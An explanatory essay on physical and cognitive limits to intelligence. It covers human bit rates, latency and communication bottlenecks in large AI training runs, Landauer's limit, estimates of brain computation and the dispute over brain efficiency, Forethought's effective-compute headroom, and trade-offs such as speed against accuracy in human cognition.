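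Human behaviour is much slower than the brain's signals. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that it runs at about 10 bits per second, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

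2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

People process information slowly even when finger speed doesn't limit them. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorise which of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements the cube was in, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Estimates for a dozen activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

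These rates count only choices that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that they include which key a person presses but not how hard. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious control of movement, though he accepted the estimate for conscious tasks.

Wiring does not explain why a person transmits only about 10 bits per second. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit that much, and the senses take in around a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the gap to people being able to follow only one train of thought at a time, but nobody knows why the brain works that way. Machines don't seem to share the restriction. By the typist's measure, a language model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters each, produces some 400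 bits per second, and a company can run many copies of it at once. In tournaments of the computer game StarCraft, organisers have had to limit machine players to a rate of action that humans can sustain.

### Werbos and Wack's communication wall

Werbos and Wack argue that communication limits AI in the same way it limits the brain. They say a "communication-energy wall" already constrains AI, and they compare the brain's white matter with attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token in a text to the others. They write that in both cases the resources needed for communication grow faster than those needed for computation, which eventually prevents further growth.

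The comparison conflates brain size with text length. White matter grows with the size of the brain, but the computation required for attention grows with the square of the length of the text. A developer can make a model ten times larger without lengthening the texts it processes.

Attention is also a small part of the arithmetic in most training. An example network from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph has inner layers about 49,000 numbers wide. Attention would need about 4% as much arithmetic as those layers for a text of 2,000 tokens, the same amount for about 49,000 tokens, and about 20 times as much for a million. This is why developers use sparse attention for very long texts, in which each token relates to only some of the others.

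Werbos and Wack give no measurements from training runs, and they list ways around the wall. They compare sparse attention and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, to the way primate brains have fewer long-range connections. Another option is a state space model, which does not compare every token with every other. If these designs perform well, the wall would change how developers build models without limiting what AI can do. Communication can still outgrow computation in AI, but the clearest case is training a single model on a very large number of chips.

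### How communication limits training runs

Companies train large models on tens of thousands of chips, which share the arithmetic and exchange results. Splitting the same work among more chips gives each a smaller piece, and smaller pieces need more communication per calculation. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows and columns takes *n*³ multiplications but involves only about 3*n*² numbers, including the result. Halving *n* cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. With one-byte numbers, it needs matrices of about 900 rows and columns to use its full arithmetic speed.

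Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a three-month training run on H100s can reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP before the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Extra chips still speed up larger runs, but each contributes less.

Latency, the delay before a result arrives, sets a harder limit, because some steps have to follow one another. A model learns from its data in batches and has to finish one batch before it starts the next. For each batch, the calculation runs forwards through every layer and then back again. In the 100-block network above, that takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips a company buys. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can learn from at most

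2.2 billion × 4 million ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens

A common rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). The largest model would then have about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the whole run would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

In late 2024, when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published these estimates, the largest training run had used about 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest runs were growing 4.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would be near 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about a tenth of the size at which H100s would start to wait for data, and about a ten-thousandth of the latency limit. At the same pace, runs would reach the lower threshold in 2028.

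Better connections between chips could postpone the problem. Nvidia's NVLink, which connects chips within a machine, carries data several times faster than InfiniBand, which usually connects separate machines. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated runs with NVLink speeds everywhere, with all delays ten times shorter, and with both. The table gives the run size at which each chip's useful output falls below 80% of what it could achieve alone.

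| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Sparse model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s with ordinary connections | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speeds everywhere | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse one, such as a mixture of experts, uses only some. With ordinary connections, sparsity raises the threshold about threefold. The gain is limited because splitting a batch among experts gives each one fewer tokens, which makes its matrices smaller. The two hardware improvements help far more together than separately, because removing one bottleneck leaves the other in place. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut in delays may be the most possible without a major change in technology.

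Changes to the training method might help even more. The latency limit grows with the square of the batch size and falls with the square of the number of layers, so doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers would quadruple it, as would training for six months instead of three. But past a certain size, a larger batch teaches the model little more per step, and researchers disagree about how quickly that size grows as models improve. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a cautious assumption about this growth for their main estimates. A more optimistic assumption, based on DeepSeek's results, moves the point at which H100s start to wait from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

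All these figures come from a theoretical model that ignores chip failures, so the real thresholds could be lower. Unless computing becomes much cheaper, however, a company would probably run out of money before it reached the latency limit. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars, and the latency limit is twenty times that amount of computation.

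## How far brains and computers are from physical limits

How far the price of computing can fall depends partly on how much energy each operation takes. Physics sets a minimum energy for one kind of operation, erasing information. Some writers on AI have used that minimum to argue that machines have enormous room to improve on brains, and others to argue that they have almost none.

### Landauer's limit

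A bit is a physical system with two distinguishable states, 0 and 1. Erasing it means resetting it to 0 whichever state it was in, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the total number of possible microscopic states shrink, so the number available to the surroundings has to at least double. This raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature *T*, that means releasing heat of at least

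*E* = *kT* ln 2

The physicist Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin it comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Converting this into FLOP per joule requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note, assumes 8-bit numbers. Each operation turns two of these numbers into one, which erases 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds the total to 10, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. It estimates that chips in early 2025 achieved about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so their efficiency could improve about three-million-fold, or 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

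Ten erasures is close to the minimum for an ordinary 8-bit operation. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) calculates that the brain's 20 watts could power about 10²¹ idealised 8-bit operations a second, but only about 10¹⁹ with current designs for digital multipliers. The second figure implies roughly 700 erasures per operation, which lowers the limit to 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule. Chips could then improve their energy efficiency by 4.7 orders of magnitude before reaching the limit, instead of 6.5.

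Reversible computing could avoid Landauer's minimum, which applies only when information is lost. For example, replacing *x* and *y* with their sum loses information, but replacing them with *x* and *x* + *y* does not, because subtraction recovers *y*. A reversible computer would use only steps that can be undone, copy out its answer, and then run backwards to clear its memory. Carlsmith notes that, in theory, such a machine could do arbitrarily complicated computations with very few erasures and a manageable increase in computation and memory. It would have to run slowly to keep other energy losses small, and engineers disagree about whether anyone can build a practical one. Cooling an ordinary computer lowers the minimum energy per bit erased, but on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

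### How much computation matches a brain

To compare a brain with these limits, one needs to know how much computing it does. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. His main method counts signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each one gives

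10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Allowing 100 to a million FLOP per second for each of the 10¹¹ neurons to "decide" whether to fire gives the same range.

Other methods start from a part of the brain that computers can roughly imitate, or from how much information the brain moves around.

| Method | Estimate for the whole brain (operations per second) |
|---|---|
| Counting spikes at synapses | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
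| Scaling up the retina, treated as a detector of edges and motion | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Scaling up neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Scaling up image-recognition networks | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Comparing the brain's communication with that of supercomputers | 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |

The ranges are so wide mainly because nobody knows which details of a neuron matter to what the brain can do. If a synapse only multiplies a signal by a fixed strength, one FLOP per spike is enough. If the exact timing of spikes matters, or if the branches of each neuron do complex processing themselves, the number could be much higher. Scaling up one detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would give about 10²¹ FLOP per second for the whole brain. The retina estimates are also uncertain because the brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one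 compares mass, neurons, synapses or something else.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the human brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are estimates of what would suffice, and the minimum could be far lower, because the brain is only one example of a system with these abilities and evolution could not redesign it from scratch.

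If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which is about five times Forethought's figure for chips and nearly six orders of magnitude below its figure for the Landauer limit. Over the full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the brain is between 20 times less efficient and 500 times more efficient than a chip. By this measure both are far from the limit, with the brain four to eight orders of magnitude short of it.

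### The dispute over brain efficiency

Jacob Cannell, who has written about brains and AI hardware, argues that this comparison uses the wrong limit. In *Brain Efficiency*, written partly in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, he estimates that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the best energy efficiency possible for its size. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had estimated the gap at about six orders of magnitude.

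Cannell first argues that reliable computation takes much more energy than the Landauer minimum of about 0.02 electronvolts per bit. A bit that holds only the minimum flips at random nearly half the time, and at 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is about 1%. A chip with billions of transistors, each switching a billion times a second, needs closer to 1 electronvolt per bit, around 50 times the minimum.

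Cannell treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each using at least one bit's energy to pass a bit along. This gives 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's wiring at an average of 10 bits per second.

Cannell then adds the power needed by the synapses, which he models as analogue multipliers with up to 8 bits of precision. If a signal consists of *N* charged particles, their number varies randomly by about √*N*, so telling apart the 256 levels of an 8-bit signal takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. At 0.1 electronvolts each, one multiplication takes about 6,500 electronvolts, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second add 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell takes the brain's actual power as 10 watts, so even at the low end of his total, the brain's energy efficiency could improve by less than a factor of 100.

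He explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Its neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second. A machine with equivalent parts running a thousand times faster would use 10 kilowatts. One running a million times faster would use 10 megawatts and, if it were the size of a brain, would become hotter than the surface of the sun.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes each of his energy estimates. A reliable bit has to hold more energy, but a machine can in principle recover all but *kT* ln 2 of it when erasing the bit. Moving a bit has no minimum energy because it doesn't erase the bit. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. A machine can also multiply digitally instead of with analogue signals, and the reply puts the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication below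 0.32 electronvolts, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's estimate. That figure leaves out intermediate steps, but even with 700 erasures the minimum would be about 13 electronvolts, some 500 times less than Cannell's.

Cannell answered that he had meant conventional, irreversible computers, which lose all the energy of each bit. Optical links lose little but are too bulky for the short connections inside a chip, and he considers superconducting ones impractical for the foreseeable future. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". This is a large concession, because it turns a claim about physics into a forecast about engineering, and future engineers may find designs he has ruled out.

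Critics disputed even the narrower claim. Cannell helped fund a contest for technical arguments about his thesis, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* lists the winning entries. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, rejected the model of a wire as a chain of tiny bits. In a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole length almost simultaneously, so no segment has to copy a bit from its neighbour.

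Another entry tested the bound on a real coaxial cable, 100 metres long. If 1 watt of signal goes in at 5 gigahertz, 0.094 watts comes out and the cable turns 0.906 watts into heat. Shannon's formula gives the cable a capacity of about 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is

0.906 / (1.6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵ millimetres) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre

Cannell's lower bound was about 10⁻¹⁴, more than a hundred times higher. A coaxial cable is far too thick to use inside a chip, where wires do lose 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹³ joules, but the example shows that this loss comes from the constraints of chip design, not from a law of nature. The contest's organiser, a self-described layman in these matters, had given a talk on Cannell's view. He came away from the contest much more sceptical of it, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

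It remains plausible that nobody could build a much more efficient brain of the same size out of conventional parts. Cannell's evidence that the brain's software is also near a limit is weaker. He points out that people recognise objects in so few steps that the visual system can hardly be using more than it needs, and that artificial networks trained on images develop features similar to those in the visual system. Neither fact is much evidence of how efficiently people do science or plan ahead, and he excludes the methods people learn for such work from his analysis.

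### More joules, more computation

Energy efficiency determines how much energy a given amount of thinking takes, but not how much a machine can do, because a data centre can supply far more power than the 20 watts a brain uses.

If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it would use 100 watts at Forethought's figure of 10¹³ FLOP per joule, or about 24 cents of electricity a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it takes 10¹⁷, the electricity would cost $24 a day. Most skilled workers earn more than that in an hour.

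Memory can be a tighter constraint than arithmetic. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a single high-end graphics chip of 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. About a thousand chips together could hold the network and run about a thousand copies of it at once, so even the smallest economical installation would run many copies.

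When a critic attributed to Cannell the view that AI must stay near human level, he replied that he certainly did not believe it. He expects later machines to run brain-scale minds on about 10 watts each, which would allow up to a trillion of them on the world's near-future power supply. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could make itself vastly more capable within days by rewriting its own software on its existing hardware. Anyone who cites his work for step 3 of the trade-off argument, that machines face the same limits as brains, attributes a stronger claim to him than he made.

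### Forethought's estimates of the room above today's AI

In March 2025, Forethought roughly estimated that effective compute could grow by 23 orders of magnitude on Earth before reaching physical limits, ignoring human constraints such as regulation. Software would contribute 12 of these, chip technology 6 and producing more chips 5. Capturing all the sun's energy would add another 9. The inputs to these estimates vary greatly in quality.

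| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of world electricity | 0.1–0.3% | Estimated from current use |
| Possible increase in that share | 100 times | Judgement |
| Solar power on Earth, compared with present energy use | 3,000 times | Physical estimate |
| Efficiency of current chips | 10¹³ FLOP per joule | Measured, rounded |
| Energy to erase a bit | *kT* ln 2 | Physical law |
| Erasures per operation | 10 | Assumption |
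| Computation in a human lifetime of learning | 10²⁴ FLOP | Estimated from the brain |
| Training computation for GPT-6 | 10²⁹ FLOP | Extrapolation |
| Improvement beyond human learning | 4–10 orders of magnitude | Guess |

The estimate for chip production multiplies the first rows together. A hundredfold larger share of 3,000 times as much energy is 300,000 times today's supply, or a little over 5 orders of magnitude. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much energy as humanity uses, so producing 3,000 times as much would mean capturing about a third of it. It is unclear whether anyone would cover so much of the planet with solar panels.

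Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current kind of chip could become about 200 times more efficient, which is a little over 2 of the 6 orders of magnitude. The rest depends on unknown technology that approaches Landauer's limit.

Software accounts for half the total and has the weakest support. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years. GPT-6 did not exist in early 2025, so Forethought assumed that OpenAI would train it with 10²⁹ FLOP, repeating the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, people would be learning with 100,000 times less computation than GPT-6, and software could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.

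Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for learning better than people do. It reasons that people spend little of their lives in focused study, that machines could learn from much better material, and that the brain has had too little training for its size. The brain's algorithms also have to work within biological constraints. Some people learn far better than others, and evolution searches blindly, which both suggest that better designs exist. These are good reasons to expect some improvement, but they don't establish how large it would be.

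The numbers come from a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, who asked various people how large each gain might be and had others review the answers. The high guesses add up to about 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of the range to 10, partly because some gains might overlap. Adding their range of 4 to 10 to the earlier 5 gives 9 to 15, and Forethought's 12 is the midpoint.

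The first 5 orders of magnitude are uncertain too. On Carlsmith's range for the brain, a lifetime of learning takes 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gap to a model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP could be 3 to 7 orders of magnitude. The software total would then be 7 to 17 orders of magnitude.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6, apparently without publishing its training compute. Forethought's assumption of 10²⁹ FLOP now looks high. If the largest training runs kept growing at the pace that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reported in 2024, those of late 2026 would use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a fiftieth as much. Using that number cuts the gap to human learning from 5 orders of magnitude to 3.3, and the midpoint for software from 12 to about 10. The assumption that GPT-6's operations are as useful as the brain's is harder to correct, because AI is ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, by varying amounts.

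### Lower and differently built estimates

If we accept only the comparison with human learning, and none of the gains beyond it, the limit on software gains is 3 to 5 orders of magnitude. Cannell's view is close to this. In the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, he says that brain efficiency and the record of scaling suggest some, but limited, room for better software. He and Forethought disagree mainly about whether the brain is a good guide to the best possible learner. Cannell thinks evolution and engineering are converging on the same efficient design, whereas Forethought treats the brain as a first working version.

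In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, progress levels off as AI approaches "the limits of intelligence". The group focuses on research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and measures it against the spread of ability among human researchers. Davidson and Houlden instead look at how much less computation AI needs to reach the same performance. A ceiling in units of human talent can sound much lower than one in orders of magnitude of compute, even if both describe the same machine.

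The group's definition of superintelligence is also modest compared with a trillionfold gain. The AI has to exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin by which those humans exceed the median professional. The model's limits usually have little effect on how quickly AI reaches that level. In an earlier forecast from the same project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), AI went from superhuman coding to superintelligence in about a year with no increase in training compute. In both forecasts, the forecasters therefore assume that better software alone can take AI well beyond the best humans. The forecasts are not independent evidence for this, since the forecasters chose the limit themselves.

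### From effective compute to capability

A gain of twelve orders of magnitude in effective compute means that new software does what today's software would do with a trillion times as much computation. It does not make a mind a trillion times more capable, and how much it helps depends on the task. A trillion is about forty doublings, so the gain would add about 40 points to a score that rises by one point with each doubling, but almost nothing to a score already near its maximum.

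Nobody can check the equivalence at this scale, either, because a training run a trillion times larger than today's is out of reach. Present methods might stop improving long before that scale.

The source of the gain also matters. Cheaper training does not necessarily make a model cheaper to run. More chips allow more copies and more experiments, but a single training run can use only a limited number. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that latency limits a three-month run to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. That is only four orders of magnitude above the estimate for late 2026, whereas Forethought expects chip technology and production together to add eleven. Unless latency falls or training methods change, much of that hardware would have to be used for something other than training one larger model.

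Davidson attempted a conversion earlier, in a report for the funder Coefficient Giving. His best guess was that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. By that guess, 4 orders of magnitude would take AI most of the way from a useful assistant to a full replacement for human workers. But the scale ends at 100% of the tasks that people do, so it doesn't show how much more capable another 4 would make an AI.

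## Whether stronger mental abilities cost people and animals other abilities

Step 1 of the trade-off argument says that every finite mind, even one with far more computation than a brain, has to give up one ability to gain another. Psychologists and biologists have proposed many such trade-offs in people and animals. Some follow from what it takes to do a task at all, while others have turned out much less general than they first seemed.

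### The main trade-offs in cognitive science

Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, sort the known trade-offs by four properties. Performance is how well a system produces its intended result. Efficiency is how little time, energy and machinery it needs. Robustness is how well it copes with noise and damage, and flexibility is how wide a range of inputs it can handle. Improving one property usually worsens another, and Del Giudice and Crespi apply this to machines as well as brains.

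Researchers have studied three of the trade-offs extensively. People who answer faster make more mistakes (speed against accuracy). An animal that looks for a better patch of food isn't eating from the best patch it already knows (exploring against exploiting). Someone who concentrates hard on a task is less easily distracted but may be slower to switch tasks (stability against flexibility).

A system can often ease a trade-off between two properties by giving up some of a third. Statisticians do this when they average the predictions of many models. Each model fits its data closely but is sensitive to noise. Averaging cancels much of the noise and keeps the close fit, but it takes more computation. Del Giudice and Crespi also describe a mathematical analysis of genetic networks in which a centralised network can be both flexible and robust, but only if it runs slowly. A machine with computation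 and time to spare could make both of these trades more easily than a brain can.

### Speed against accuracy in numbers

Psychologists often describe quick decisions with a drift-diffusion model. Suppose a person has to say whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. The evidence in the person's mind starts at zero. It drifts towards the correct answer at a rate *v*, the strength of the signal, while noise pushes it randomly in both directions. The person answers when the evidence reaches a threshold, which is +*a* for the correct answer and −*a* for the wrong one. If the noise alone would spread the evidence by a standard deviation of 1 after one second, then

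probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*va*))

average decision time = (*a* / *v*) × tanh(*va*) seconds

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as *va* grows.

| Signal (*v*) | Threshold (*a*) | Correct answers | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.19 seconds |
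| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 seconds |

With a signal of 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts errors from 12% to 2% but makes decisions take two and a half times as long. Doubling the signal and leaving the threshold at 1 cuts errors by the same amount and makes decisions faster. Someone with a stronger signal still has to choose between speed and accuracy, but can be both faster and more accurate than someone with a weaker one.

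Averaging several noisy signals can produce a better one. Averaging four independent signals halves the noise, which helps as much as doubling the signal once the threshold is adjusted to match. Brains can do this with extra neurons or synapses, which use more energy, as described earlier, and machines can do it with extra hardware. It works only if the errors are independent, so averaging four copies of an AI model that all make the same mistake doesn't help.

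### Why people aren't smarter already

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that natural selection has already balanced competing demands, so a drug that improves one ability will often do harm elsewhere. They were trying to explain why people have not already evolved better memory or longer attention if these are so useful. Some of the necessary changes look easy. Adding extra NMDA receptors, molecules involved in learning, to the hippocampus can improve memory, yet they knew of no natural population that has them.

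The harm can occur within a single task, because it is possible to have too much of an ability. Hills and Hertwig's example is how long to attend to one thing before moving on, a case of exploring against exploiting. Suppose that *t* seconds on a target bring a total payoff of 1 − e^(−0.6*t*), so that each further second brings less, and that switching to a new target takes 5 seconds. The payoff per second is then

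(1 − e^(−0.6*t*)) / (*t* + 5)

This is 0.075 for someone who stays 1 second, peaks at 0.104 for someone who stays about 2.9 seconds, and falls to 0.067 for someone who stays 10. A drug that lengthens attention would therefore help people who give up too soon and hurt people who already get the timing right. Some stimulants seem to work like this. Hills and Hertwig cite one experiment in which modafinil improved performance only in people with lower IQs, and another in which an amphetamine helped low scorers on a word-association test but made high scorers do worse.

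The peak depends on the switching time. If switching took 1 second instead of 5, the best time to stay would be about 1.5 seconds and the payoff would reach 0.237 per second, more than twice as much, though too much attention would still lower it. So if more of an ability makes people worse at a task, that is little evidence of how well a differently built mind could do it.

Improving one ability can also harm another. Suppose two abilities draw on the same resource and both have diminishing returns. If evolution has already found the best split, moving more of the resource to one ability loses more in the other than it gains. Hills and Hertwig concluded that a "supermind" with every ability enhanced was extremely unlikely. But they also wrote that the human mind need not be optimally designed, because selection finds the best outcome only within the constraints of a species' body and environment.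 Their argument is a good reason to expect side effects from a drug meant to enhance cognition, but it applies much less to a mind that evolution did not build, such as an AI.

### When evolution leaves room for improvement

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) used the same question to test proposed human enhancements. If a change would be an improvement, why haven't people already evolved to have it? Anyone who can't answer should suspect that the change has a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

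People evolved in an environment where food was often scarce and a large head made birth dangerous. Food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesarean sections, so a brain that is somewhat larger or uses more energy might be worth having today even though it was not before. Brain size correlates modestly with cognitive ability in people, at about 0.33.

People may also want something different from what evolution selected for. Greater mathematical ability could make someone's life better without leading to more surviving children. Bostrom and Sandberg caution that the change must have some effect that reduced reproduction, and that one should identify this effect before deciding it is harmless.

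Finally, evolution may have been unable to build the improvement. Cells cannot make diamond teeth or high-performance silicon chips. Evolution can also get stuck on a design that only a large change would improve. The appendix may be an example. Removing it seems to be beneficial, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution can't shrink it away gradually. And a useful mutation can take many generations to spread.

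AI passes this test easily. It runs on chips, has an electricity supply that no animal had, and does not have to survive or reproduce on the savannah. The human balance of abilities is therefore weak evidence about the best balance for a machine. But Bostrom and Sandberg say that a human enhancement that passes the test can still fail for other reasons, and the same is true of AI. The test also does not measure how large an improvement is possible.

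### Savants, exceptional memory and a chimpanzee

Savants are perhaps the most striking evidence that one strong ability can weaken others. They have an exceptional skill, such as calculating dates or drawing from memory, alongside serious difficulties elsewhere. Part of this pattern comes from the definition, since people are called savants only if they also have a disability. Inducing the skill experimentally would provide better evidence. Hills and Hertwig cite experiments by Allan Snyder in which magnetic pulses temporarily suppressed part of the brain in healthy people and brought out savant-like skills. If that effect is reliable, some ordinary brain processes do interfere with others.

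Exceptional memory may also weaken other abilities. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces because they changed with every expression. Hills and Hertwig suggest that a memory full of detail made it harder for him to pick out what mattered. But he was one unusual man, and his trouble with faces might have had another cause.

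London taxi drivers have to learn the layout of the whole city, while bus drivers follow fixed routes. In a 2006 study that Del Giudice and Crespi describe, the taxi drivers had more tissue than the bus drivers in one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and less in another. They were also worse at learning new spatial information. This looks like competition for space inside the brain, although the people who choose these two jobs may differ in other ways that explain the results.

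The best-known case in animals is a chimpanzee called Ayumu. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed him numerals scattered over a touchscreen, then covered them with white squares. He had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When five numerals appeared for only about a fifth of a second, Ayumu was right about 80% of the time and university students about 40%. Matsuzawa proposed that human ancestors lost this kind of memory as they gained language.

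But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that people who practised the task could match him, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson found much the same the following year. The experiment therefore does not show that people have a worse memory of this kind, or that they lost it to make room for language. Even if people did make that trade-off, an AI system would not have to, because a computer can store an exact image of the screen without any loss to its language skills.

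### Why abilities rise together across people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest, which is the opposite of what one might expect if abilities competed. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and explained the positive correlations by a single statistical factor, the general factor. Mayr and Grätz (2024), in *Does cognitive control have a general stability/flexibility tradeoff problem?*, call these correlations ubiquitous. AI models' scores on different benchmarks are also positively correlated.

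Positive correlations do not mean that there are no trade-offs. Families who spend more on housing often spend more on cars as well, because some families have more money, even though nobody can spend the same pound twice. Minds can work in the same way. Suppose, as in the earlier example of *x* and *y*, that each person's scores on two abilities add up to a fixed budget. People differ in their budgets and in how they split them. If the budget and the split are unrelated, the correlation between the two abilities across people is

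(*B* − *D*) / (*B* + *D*)

where *B* is the variance of the budgets and *D* is the variance of the difference between a person's two scores. If budgets have a standard deviation of 4 and differences one of 2, the correlation is (16 − 4) / (16 + 4) = +0.6, although everyone faces a strict trade-off. If the two standard deviations are swapped, it is −0.6.

The budget could be anything that helps the whole brain. Del Giudice and Crespi suggest the condition of the brain's white matter. People with higher IQs often use less energy in the brain on fairly easy tasks, which is surprising if better performance takes more energy. Better-insulated nerve fibres could explain this, because they carry signals with less noise and waste less energy.

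The general factor therefore can't refute step 1, but it counts against step 2, the claim that humans are near the best achievable balance. Some people do better than others on almost every kind of test, so the typical person is well inside the frontier of what a human brain can do. The most able people might still be close to it. One hint is Spearman's finding that abilities differ more within a person at higher levels of general intelligence, as they would if trade-offs became tighter near the top. But Del Giudice and Crespi warn that this pattern may depend on features of human minds that machines don't share.

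### Can people be both focused and flexible?

Comparing stability with flexibility is a useful way to test how strict these trade-offs are, because psychologists can measure both in the same experiment. In a typical task-switching experiment, a cue before each trial shows people which of two simple rules to apply, such as judging a number's size or judging whether it is odd. People are slower when the rule has just changed, and a small slowdown indicates flexibility. They are also slower when the other rule would give a different answer, and a small slowdown in that case indicates stability.

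For years the usual view was that a single setting controls both mental stability and flexibility, so that more of one means less of the other. Good evidence supports this. People are slower to switch rules after a trial in which the two rules conflicted, as if they had narrowed their focus and could not widen it in time. *Touchscreen-paradigm for mice reveals cross-species evidence for an antagonistic relationship*, from 2014, reports the trade-off in mice and people. In *Control dilemma*, people who faced more distractors became more stable and less flexible, and a model with one shared setting fitted their behaviour better than models with two.

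Other experiments have found that people can adjust stability and flexibility separately. Geddert and Egner (2024), in *Contextual control demands determine whether stability and flexibility trade off*, analysed experiments that varied how often the rule changed and how often the rules conflicted. Frequent changes encourage flexibility, and frequent conflicts encourage stability. People adapted to the two frequencies independently. A trade-off appeared mostly when the task encouraged only one of the two abilities, rather than both or neither. Geddert and Egner had predicted this from the idea that control takes effort, so people use less of it where they don't need it.

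Geddert, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2025) compared four mathematical models on two datasets in *Modeling of control over task switching and cross-task interference*. Both two-dimensional models could reproduce the main patterns, but neither one-dimensional model could. The best model allowed stability and flexibility to interact but did not require it, so some people may still trade one for the other in some situations.

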